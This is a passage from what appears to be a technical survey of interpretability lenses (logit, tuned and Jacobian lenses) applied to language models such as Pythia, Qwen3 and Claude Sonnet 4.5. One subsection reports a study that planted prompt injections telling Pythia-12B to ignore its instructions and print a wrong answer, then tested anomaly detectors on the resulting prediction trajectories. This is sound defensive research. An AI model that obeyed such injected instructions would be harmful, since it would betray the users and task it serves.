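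A direct test would be to replace an outlier coordinate with its average value and decode the state again. If the outlier causes the misreading, the decoded words should now fit the text. Replacing it with zero would be a worse test, because the coordinate may never take that value when the network runs normally.

### Directions the unembedding matrix barely reads

A hidden state can also carry information along directions that hardly affect any token's score. The singular value decomposition finds these directions by splitting the unembedding matrix into separate channels:

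W_U h = σ_1 (v_1 · h) u_1 + σ_2 (v_2 · h) u_2 + …

Each v is a direction in the hidden state, at right angles to all the others, and v · h measures how far the state extends along it. Each u is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary. Each unit of v · h adds σ times u to the scores, where σ is the singular value. When σ is close to zero, even a large change in the state along v barely changes the scores.

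GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix has 768 singular directions. Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, and that a group of neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after the drop. These neurons, called entropy neurons, change the output indirectly, through the final layer normalization.

The three-word model shows this effect if it gets a third coordinate with zero weight in every row of its unembedding matrix. For the state (1, 7, 0), the lens gives "the" a probability of 77.9%. For (1, 7, 10), the words keep the same order but "the" falls to 62.1%, because the normalization divides a larger state by a larger number. The neurons thus lower the model's confidence without changing its top-ranked word. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity, once with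 the normalization factor free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the factor constant removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" and found that the large vector at the first token of Llama 2 13B lies almost completely within them. This vector acts as an attention sink. Attention must distribute a fixed total over the tokens so far, even when part of the model has nothing useful to copy. Sending the surplus to the first token does little harm if the content there barely affects the scores.

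To see whether dark directions do anything else, Cancedda swapped the dark components of different texts at matching positions. The first token's state is the same in every text, so the swap left the sink intact. Disturbing the sink sharply worsened general prediction, but this swap did not. Cancedda concluded that sinks are the main purpose of the dark directions.

More recent experiments suggest that dark components also carry information about the context. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) left the first token alone and swapped dark components at the later positions, four layers at a time. In one test, a model read a sequence of 64 random tokens twice. It can normally predict the second pass almost perfectly by copying the first, but the swap cut Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy by up to 95%. As a control, they swapped directions from the middle of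 the spectrum, adjusted to do the same damage to ordinary text prediction, and copying remained largely intact.

The same study used passages containing a false fact to test whether a model would follow the passage or its stored knowledge. Scrambling the dark components across positions in layers 20 to 23 had a large effect on Qwen3-8B and a smaller one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It did little harm to either model's performance on questions about cities asked without a passage.

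| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions scrambled | Dark directions scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prefers the passage's answer | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prefers the true answer, no passage | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prefers the passage's answer | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prefers the true answer, no passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

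This conflicts less with the earlier work than it may seem, because average loss can hide the failure of one specific ability. Cancedda measured average prediction on web text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found little damage to ordinary text at most layers. The experiments show that at least one model relies on directions that have almost no effect on the logit lens's output, but they don't show that a better lens could turn those directions into words. The directions might instead hold something like an address that helps attention find the right place in the passage.

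At the other end of the spectrum, Llama 2 has one singular value much larger than the rest, and its direction closely tracks how frequent each token is. Even a small component along this direction raises or lowers the scores of common words together. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, tested the link between singular directions and common words in a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. They derived a hidden state that would predict an "average" token from word frequencies alone, then removed one singular direction at a time. The scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when the removed direction came from either end of the spectrum.

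The result for the weakly read end may not hold for real states. Working backwards through the matrix means dividing by each singular value, so the constructed state can be very large along directions with tiny singular values, even if real states are not. Still, removing both ends from real text embeddings improved their scores on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1%, so the directions do seem to add something unhelpful there. But those embeddings come from the last layer, where common words are often a reasonable guess at what follows, so they are weaker evidence about the filler that lenses return in middle layers.

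### Concepts with no single token

A vocabulary lens can return only entries in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The Jacobian lens shows it as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. A more abstract concept may be a single direction in the model but spread thinly over many tokens, none of which ranks high. The lens also leaves out relations between concepts, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them.

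Changing coordinates would not help a lens express a concept that no single token names, because the output would still be a list of individual tokens. If a readout fails for this reason, it should contain fragments or loosely related words even at layers where the same lens works well on simple nouns. The obvious alternative is a decoder that produces whole phrases.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes a transformer whose units respond to their inputs in a nearly yes-or-no way, which makes it easier to tell what each one detects. In the MLP layers, 78% of the inputs to these units were selective detectors, but only about half decoded to a recognizable category of words, even after correcting for each layer's coordinates. Those that didn't mostly represented abstract concepts, which became readable as tokens only in the final layers. The proportion could differ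 in an ordinary model, whose units are less clear-cut.

Gurnee and colleagues found a hint in Sonnet 4.5 that single-token directions are only approximations. They compared these directions with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into a few active parts without using the vocabulary. In some middle layers, the next MLP amplified the features that best matched the Jacobian lens more than it amplified the single-token directions. They take this as a sign that the features lie closer to the directions the model uses.

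### Missing information or another format

Information is rarely completely absent from a hidden state. If two prompts differ in one fact, attention can carry some trace of the difference to later positions from the first layer on, so the hidden states there will almost never be identical. But the trace matters only if it contains enough information for the later layers to use.

A second decoder can show that information is present in a layer's state. A fixed matrix contains no facts about a text it was not fitted to, so if it recovers the right word from that text, the state must have contained the word or something that reliably goes with it. Failure to recover the word proves much less, since another decoder might succeed.

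Interventions add evidence that the model uses information the logit lens misses. Swapping dark components, which barely affect the lens's scores, changed what Qwen3-8B copied and which answer it favored. The information was therefore present, even though the lens did not show it.

A measurement that involves no vocabulary also helps. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input embeddings of two country names in different proportions and put each blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At each layer, they measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed names. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% depth, it stayed near one of the unmixed states and switched abruptly between them.

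The Jacobian lens starts to give coherent readouts at about the same depth, so its starting point seems to reflect a real change in the model. But in the first few layers, the lens ranked neither country's name highly, even though the states for the two countries already differed along the measured line. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the first third of the network holds content that the model could put into words or only earlier stages of processing.

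A readout can also lack a label for a property that the model seems to use. The same study gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When prompted for the next word, the model produced "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top tokens of the Jacobian lens while the model processed the passage. When prompted for the part of speech instead, the model answered correctly, and related labels appeared at three positions in the same text. The missing label in the first case clearly didn't mean that the model had failed to use the grammar. It might have represented the part of speech in a form that the lens can't map to a word, or it might have favoured a set of suitable words without representing their category separately. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to find a direction for the category and show that changing it changes the kind of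 word that follows.

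## The tuned lens and what it gains by training

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 with one affine map per layer. Each map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, which could correct both a change of coordinates and a missing average. The maps are trained to predict the model's own output, and the tuned lens predicts it much better than the logit lens does. But results from 2026 suggest that the tuned lens often hides what the middle layers contain.

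### One trained map per layer

The tuned lens inserts the map just before the model's usual output step:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ converts the state at layer ℓ into the coordinates of the last layer, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator.

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. For each batch of text, the researcher runs the model and keeps the hidden state at every layer along with the final prediction. Each translator turns its layer's state into a probability distribution, and an optimizer adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the average of

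KL(p_final ‖ tuned lens(h_ℓ)),

where p_final is the model's final distribution. The target is the model's prediction, not the word that really came next in the text. This gives the translator no incentive to learn facts about language that the model doesn't know. Every translator starts as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, so an untrained tuned lens is exactly the logit lens.

The table applies three hand-picked maps to the state (1, 7) in the three-word model to show what each part of a translator can do. The model's final prediction is 80.5% for "Paris".

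| Matrix A | Vector b | State after the map | "Paris" | KL from the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0, 0) | (1, 7) | 6.5% | 1.87 nats |
| Identity | (6, 0) | (7, 7) | 33.3% | 0.52 nats |
| Quarter turn | (0, 0) | (7, −1) | 80.5% | 0 |

The constant vector removes most of the error here, but it would favour "Paris" on every other prompt too. The quarter turn is exact only in this made-up case. A real translator has to be a compromise that works across millions of tokens.

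The 2023 recipe trained the translators for 250 steps of 2^18 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. Where possible, the text came from data the developers had held out of the model's training. A full set of translators took less than an hour to train on one machine with eight Nvidia A40 chips. For the largest GPT-2, each translator's matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million. A separate unembedding matrix for each layer would need about 80 million entries per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices took longer to train and often predicted worse.

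Researchers still use much the same recipe. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) kept the original number of steps and batch size for models with up to 3 billion parameters. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained maps for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens. It used the maps to study where the hidden state holds predictive information, rather than which words the lens returns.

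### What the 2023 experiments found

Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its results varied less between separately trained models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave interpretable predictions at layers where the logit lens failed, and it removed most of the logit lens's bias.

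Translators trained on one model also work on fine-tuned versions of it. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations with an assistant, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The translators may not transfer as well after heavier retraining, since Curth and colleagues found that updating every weight can change the depth at which words become readable.

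Low perplexity and low bias are close to what the training optimizes, so they can't show that the lens relies on the same information as the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. For a direction v in the hidden state, they replaced the state's component along v with its average over a dataset and measured how much the readout changed:

influence(v) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v averaged out))

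They searched for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then averaged out the same directions in the model's hidden state and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

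A second test, on Pythia-160M, replaced the state's values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text, then checked whether the lens's probabilities changed in the same way as the model's. Agreement was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

The tuned lens therefore depends on parts of the state that the model uses. But a lens could pass these tests and still mislabel what the state contains. Suppose a state contains "Mars", which later layers turn into "red", and the lens has learned to convert "Mars" straight into "red". Removing the "Mars" direction would change both the model's answer and the lens's output, even though the lens had labeled the state "red".

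### Detecting prompt injections

Belrose and colleagues call a series of readouts from successive layers a prediction trajectory, and it might also reveal that something is wrong with an input. They gave Pythia-12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer they recorded the probability of every answer option. They then fitted standard anomaly detectors to trajectories from normal prompts only and tested them on a mixture of both kinds of prompt.

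The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. Both lens columns use the local outlier factor algorithm. The last column uses the distance between a middle-layer hidden state and the states from normal prompts, without a lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden state alone |
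|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
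| MC TACO (timing of events) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens clearly improved on the logit lens. In four of the five tasks with a perfect score, the attack had cut the model's accuracy to between 0 and 6.5%, so the trajectories probably changed a lot. But the hidden state alone did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks, so turning it into words added little. Every attack also used the same sentence apart from the wrong answer, which made the test easier.

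### Skipping layers and predicting later tokens

Other trained maps aim at a hidden state instead of the output distribution. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fitted a matrix from any layer ℓ to any later layer m by least squares, minimizing

Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_m‖²

over a sample of texts. If m is the last layer, the model's output step can decode the result. This loss counts an error in any coordinate equally, whether or not it affects the output, so a few very large coordinates could dominate the fit. The tuned lens's KL loss ignores errors that don't change the predicted probabilities.

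Such maps are mainly used to save computation by skipping layers. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) made the maps themselves need less computation by passing the state through a bottleneck 1% as wide as the original. This takes two matrices, which together have about 2% as many entries as the single full matrix.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained maps to predict tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B should continue with "New York City". From the hidden state at "in", the map estimates the final-layer state at the next position, "New", which should decode to "York". At its best layer, this method predicted the second upcoming token correctly 29.2% of the time and the fourth 15.8%. The test used only positions where the model predicted the first correctly.

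Pal and colleagues got better results with a more flexible decoder. They inserted the same hidden state into a ten-token prompt that they had optimized to draw out later tokens, then let the remaining layers run. Accuracy on the second token rose to 48.4%, with the best results from middle layers. A baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens scored less than half that.

The gap between 29.2% and 48.4% suggests that the linear map missed information in the state, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The optimized prompt came with the correct preceding token, such as "New", which makes "York" much easier to predict. The remaining layers could also compute information that the inserted state did not yet contain.

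### Answers without the steps

A map that draws on what later layers will do can make it hard to tell what a layer contains now. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, but it was the worst of the three at showing the steps towards that output.

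On the prompt that leads through "Mars" to "red", the logit lens showed both words in turn, but the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onwards. A reader who saw only the tuned lens's top words would conclude that the model had the answer early and would miss that Mars was involved. "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some layers, as did "nine" when the model silently computed 3² − 2, but words the model was likely to output took the top ranks.

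The tuned lens gave similar results on other inputs. It returned the next letter for the fluorescent protein's sequence and blank space for the face drawn with typed characters. These are reasonable forecasts of the next token, but they don't show whether the model has recognized a protein or a face.

Gurnee and colleagues think the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token will come next, then returns the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at 38% may be only a good guess for any question about a colour, rather than the model's answer. A prompt whose answer is a less common colour would help to settle this. If the lens still ranked "red" first at 38%, its output would be a guess based only on the kind of token expected.

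The training loss rewards such guesses. Suppose that whenever a colour comes next, the model's final output gives all its probability to "red" in 40% of cases, "blue" in 35% and "green" in 25%. A lens that can detect only that a colour comes next minimises its loss by returning exactly these percentages, for an average of 1.08 nats. Another lens correctly detects a planet in the state, gives the planet's name 90% and divides the rest among the colours in the same proportions. Its average loss is 3.38 nats, so training would reduce the probability it gives to the planet's name.

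More generally, if a lens could take any form, the readout with the lowest loss for a state h would be

best readout(v) = average of p_final(v) over all texts in which the model reaches h.

Training moves the affine map towards this average, which it can only approximate. The map therefore gives no weight to anything in the state that does not help predict the next token, and results that later layers usually derive from the state can appear too early.

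*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives an example of information that the next token doesn't reveal. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" at the token "Jordan", whether or not the later text will use either. The next token will probably be an ordinary word like a verb, so a perfect forecast would show the verb and miss the facts about Jordan that the state also contains. The review also argues that fitting a map to the final layer picks up related concepts that later layers have yet to compute, which is a reason to use derivatives instead.

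The model's final output includes the work of all the layers after the one being read, and a translator trained on that output can learn to imitate the usual result of that work. This weakens one of the main arguments for the tuned lens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) repeats the argument that a lens trained only on the model's output cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed, which is true of the model as a whole but not of a particular layer.

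A trained lens can still show intermediate steps, especially when a researcher decodes individual units. In the "best" to "worst" example in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, a unit at layer 5 decoded to "opposite", the step connecting the two words. But a unit at layer 3 had already promoted "worst". The model may guess the answer early and confirm it later, or the lens may have turned something associated with the answer into the answer itself, and the readouts alone don't show which.

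### A constant that ignores the text

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from adding the same vector, b_ℓ, to every hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the two lenses associate with each vocabulary token and found a cosine similarity of around 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. When they removed b_ℓ, the difference between the two readouts almost vanished.

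Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens ignores its input there. This is slightly too strong, because an identity matrix still passes the state through, so the readout can change with the text. But the improvement over the logit lens does not depend on the text. The training recipe might be part of the reason, since translators normally start as the identity and the 2023 schedule stops after 250 steps. Longer training could show whether the matrix would become more useful.

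A constant can improve a lens's scores a lot without recovering any information. A lens that returned every token's average final probability at every position, whatever the text, would have zero bias on Belrose and colleagues' measure and lower perplexity than a logit lens that returns noise. A fairer baseline for the tuned lens would be a lens with a trained constant and no access to the hidden state.

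The same problem affects the finding that models first predict common words. Gupta and colleagues ran two checks to rule out the tuned lens as the source. First, they showed that the lens's average probability for each token matches the model's final average, but a lens whose output didn't depend on the text could also match that average. Second, they retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This makes it less likely that the finding comes from frequent words dominating the lens's training, but it doesn't show that the predictions depend on the text.

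The tuned lens's predictions must depend on the hidden state to some extent, because a constant readout would rank the same token first everywhere. In Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens did not account for all the top guesses. Shuffling hidden states between texts before decoding them would show how much the predictions depend on the text. If the lens predicted the output almost as well with the wrong states, most of its accuracy would come from the constant part of its readout.

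### Forecasting the output early

The tuned lens predicts a model's final output from its intermediate layers, so it is the right tool for finding out how early that output becomes predictable. In some cases, other experiments confirm its timing.

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the valid options in a multiple-choice question filled the top ranks. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B, this layer closely matched the one at which pasting in a state from another task began to change the format of the answer. The two did not match in Llama-3-8B, where the lens ranked "neutral" near the top on a sentiment task that allowed only "positive" and "negative", making its estimated layer later.

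The depth at which a prediction settles can also measure how hard a question is. Belrose and colleagues defined prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing, and compared it with the point in training at which Pythia-12B's answer to the same question stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the two had a positive rank correlation on all eleven tasks reported, from 0.16 to 0.66, so answers that took longer to learn tended to settle in later layers. The logit lens gave a higher correlation on three tasks but a negative one on two others.

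Intermediate predictions can be more accurate than the final one. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to show that wrong examples in a prompt affect early-layer predictions less than later ones. The tuned lens extended this result to BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works badly. When the examples were wrong, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

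*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* found something similar with sequences from hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens with known probabilities, so researchers can calculate the correct prediction exactly. In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, tuned lens readouts at intermediate layers were closer to the correct distribution than the model's own output was. Some of this gain could come from the lens, since a trained map may smooth out overconfident predictions. Still, the experiment measures how good the model's prediction is at each depth, and the tuned lens is designed to estimate that prediction.

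## The Jacobian lens and how it compares

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can return words that only the later layers compute. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead uses how a small change to a hidden state alters the output of the later layers, averaged over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their tests on Claude, it was the best of the three lenses at showing unspoken intermediates, concepts that the model computes on the way to an answer but that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. It was the worst at predicting the next token.

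### From a small change to a list of words

A tiny change to one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the later layers and alters the final state at the same position. Through attention, it can also alter the final states at later positions. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the effects. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian matrix is the rate at which number i of the final state changes as number j of the earlier state changes.

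A Jacobian computed on one text mixes two things, the general effect of a direction and the particular use the model makes of it in that text. To isolate the general effect, Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts and positions:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to what models see in pretraining. The result is one matrix per layer, which goes in front of the model's usual output step:

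J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

In the three-word model, the J-lens can correct for a rotation but not for a constant shift. If the later layers rotate every state by a quarter turn, the derivative is that quarter turn, and the J-lens correctly decodes (1, 7) as "Paris" with 80.5%. If they instead add (6, −8) to every state, the derivative is the identity, because a small change passes through them unaltered. The J-lens then makes the same mistake as the logit lens, giving "the" 71.8%. A tuned lens could learn the constant, but the J-lens leaves it out, so its scores can't be improved by adding the same words to every readout.

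Each token also has its own direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. Adding a small vector δ to the state changes the score of a token with unembedding row u by about

u · (J_ℓ δ) = (J_ℓᵀ u) · δ.

For a δ of fixed length, the increase is largest when δ points along J_ℓᵀ u. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) therefore describes the J-lens vector as the steepest direction for steering the model towards its token, on average over contexts. A token ranks high in the readout when the hidden state has a large component in that direction.

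The implementation differs from the formula in a few details. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Anthropic's reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging. For prompts of equal length, this differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes. The code also skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt, because they act as attention sinks and have unusual hidden states. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy words to the readouts.

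For each prompt, computing the matrices takes one backward pass (the procedure that calculates derivatives during training) for every number in the hidden state. That is thousands of passes per prompt, but few prompts are needed. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and more data brought only modest gains. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that four prompts took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters. Once the matrices are computed, each readout takes one extra matrix multiplication. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* measured the overhead on GPT-2 medium and found that monitoring a small set of words added almost none to text generation.

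### Why a derivative can leave out "red"

A made-up example shows how the J-lens can avoid skipping ahead to the answer. Suppose one number in the hidden state, m, is 2 when the text is about Mars and 0 when it is not. The final score of "Mars" equals m. A later layer adds nothing to the score of "red" when m is below 0.9, 3 when m is above 1.1, and an amount that rises linearly from 0 to 3 in between. On a text about Mars, the final scores are 3 for "red" and 2 for "Mars", so the model outputs "red".

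A regression fits the straight line that best predicts the final score from m. The score of "red" is 0 when m is 0 and 3 when m is 2, so the slope is 1.5. Decoding m = 2 with this slope gives "red" a score of 3 and puts it ahead of "Mars". This forecast is correct, but the state at this layer contains only "Mars". The tuned lens uses a different training loss but learns from the same kind of association.

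The derivative measures only the effect of moving m slightly away from 0 or 2. No text puts m near the ramp, so this small move does not change the score of "red". The average derivative is therefore 0, and the J-lens gives "Mars" a score of 2 and "red" a score of 0. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes the same argument for real models: a tiny change does not set off the further processing that a strong "Mars" signal would.

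However, this contrast depends on how the states are distributed. If m follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 4.8% of states fall on the ramp, where the slope is 3/0.2 = 15. The average derivative is then 0.048 × 15, or about 0.73. The regression slope is also 0.73, so the two methods learn the same link from "Mars" to "red".

They agree because of Stein's lemma, a result from statistics. If a hidden state h has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and f(h) is the result of the later layers, then

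average of the Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

and the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use the lemma to interpret the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's present and future final states. They also derive the error when the distribution isn't Gaussian:

regression slope − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − mean of f) r(h)ᵀ

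r(h) measures how the slope of the log density at h differs from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this error and the error from approximating a curved function with a straight line both shrink in layers closer to the output. They suggest that this is why the J-lens fails in early layers. Their total error is hard to interpret, though, because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope, which have different units.

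Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, partly because of the very large coordinates described earlier. The disagreement is about whether real states are close enough to Gaussian for the lemma to matter, not about the lemma itself.

The behaviour of the lenses gives Ostrow and colleagues some support. If the J-lens were close to a regression, it should often skip ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does, and on Sonnet 4.5 it mostly does not. But the tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in that it predicts only the next token, includes a constant and minimizes KL divergence. A fairer test would fit a regression to the same average of present and future final states that the J-lens uses, then check whether "Mars" or "red" ranks first.

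### Three lenses on six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate word. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. For each prompt, they chose one position in advance and looked for the word there at every layer.

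The score is based on pass@k, the share of intermediates that appear among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. If the best ranks for four intermediates are 1, 3, 10 and 200, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is 75%. The score is the area under the curve of pass@k against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first gets 1.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. At the chosen positions in those two sets, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token would not be expected to show the intermediate.

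These scores overstate how useful every lens would be to someone who does not know the answer. A word counts as found if it ranks high at a single layer, and there is no separate penalty for irrelevant words above or around it. An auditor would see all of those words and have to decide which ones matter.

The interventions test whether the model uses the direction each lens identifies. In the ablation test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the hidden state's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate word, then measured the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. On multi-step facts, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Part of this difference could arise because J-lens vectors favour directions with a strong average effect on the output. Ablating the J-lens vectors of unrelated words would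 show how much of the difference this explains.

The swap test is more demanding because the model has to give one particular new answer. The researcher writes the hidden state as

h = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + rest,

where v_1 and v_2 are the vectors of two concepts and the rest is at right angles to both. Exchanging c_1 and c_2 replaces one concept with the other and leaves everything else alone. On all three sizes of Claude tested, J-lens swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses.

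The tuned lens agreed best with the model's next-token distribution, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, because the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal how the model computes it. Poor agreement alone is not evidence of quality, since a random matrix would also predict the output badly. The recovery and swap results distinguish the J-lens from a broken lens.

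They also compared the lenses' readouts with one another on ordinary text and found four ranges of depth.

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | How the readouts compare |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | No two lenses agree, and none gives meaningful words |
| About 38–58% | The J-lens begins to show intermediates, while the logit lens mostly does not |
| About 62–92% | The logit lens approaches the J-lens, while the tuned lens continues to show the expected output |
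| Last few layers | All three show the next token |

The lens vectors change with depth, as the readouts do. In the first third of the network, J-lens vectors are almost at right angles to the logit lens vectors for the same tokens. Between 38% and 58% of the way through the network, their cosine similarity climbs from near zero to around 0.7. Most of the J-lens's practical advantage therefore comes from this band, which covers about a fifth of the network. Above it, the logit lens, which Gurnee and colleagues call very useful in practice, shows much of the same content without requiring a Jacobian.

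A small open model shows a similar gap. *J-Space* (2026) applied both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The logit lens first showed "spider" after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

### How much comes from later positions

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates and counts effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Including later tokens could matter a great deal for facts that a model retrieves before they are needed.

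Gurnee and colleagues built one version of the J-lens that counts only effects at the same position and another that counts only effects at later positions. In a third version, they fixed the attention patterns, so that a change to the hidden state could alter what attention copies but not where it copies from. They describe the results as fairly consistent across versions, although fixing the attention patterns sometimes increased the effect of ablations.

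*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* draws a stronger conclusion from the same results. It attributes most of the gain to later tokens, because the same-position version beat the logit lens only slightly. It also cautions that the score counts a word's best rank at any layer. Many intermediates probably remain in the state until late in the network, where the logit lens also works well, so revealing them earlier would do little to raise a same-position lens's score.

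Yan and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen3-8B with the same six types of prompt. They counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate was in the top 10, so a word that stays there across more layers or positions scores higher.

| Prompt set | All effects | Same position only | Later positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Multi-step facts | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
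| Multilingual | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 |
| Typos | 14.40 | 16.11 | 10.78 |
| Average | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 |

The same-position version kept 91% of the average count, which suggests that later tokens matter less than the review concluded. Later tokens clearly helped on multi-step facts but were much less useful for arithmetic, where a lens based only on later positions lost half the count. Both results could still hold, because Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens. If it had also scored about 17 on this measure, later tokens would still explain most of the J-lens's lead over it.

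### Which directions survive the averaging

An average of many matrices can differ from all of them. Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians for four open models on text ranging from Wikipedia to Python code. The singular values of the average Jacobian had a visibly different pattern from those of the individual Jacobians. They then identified which directions the averaging favours.

For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the averaged effect is the product of three quantities:

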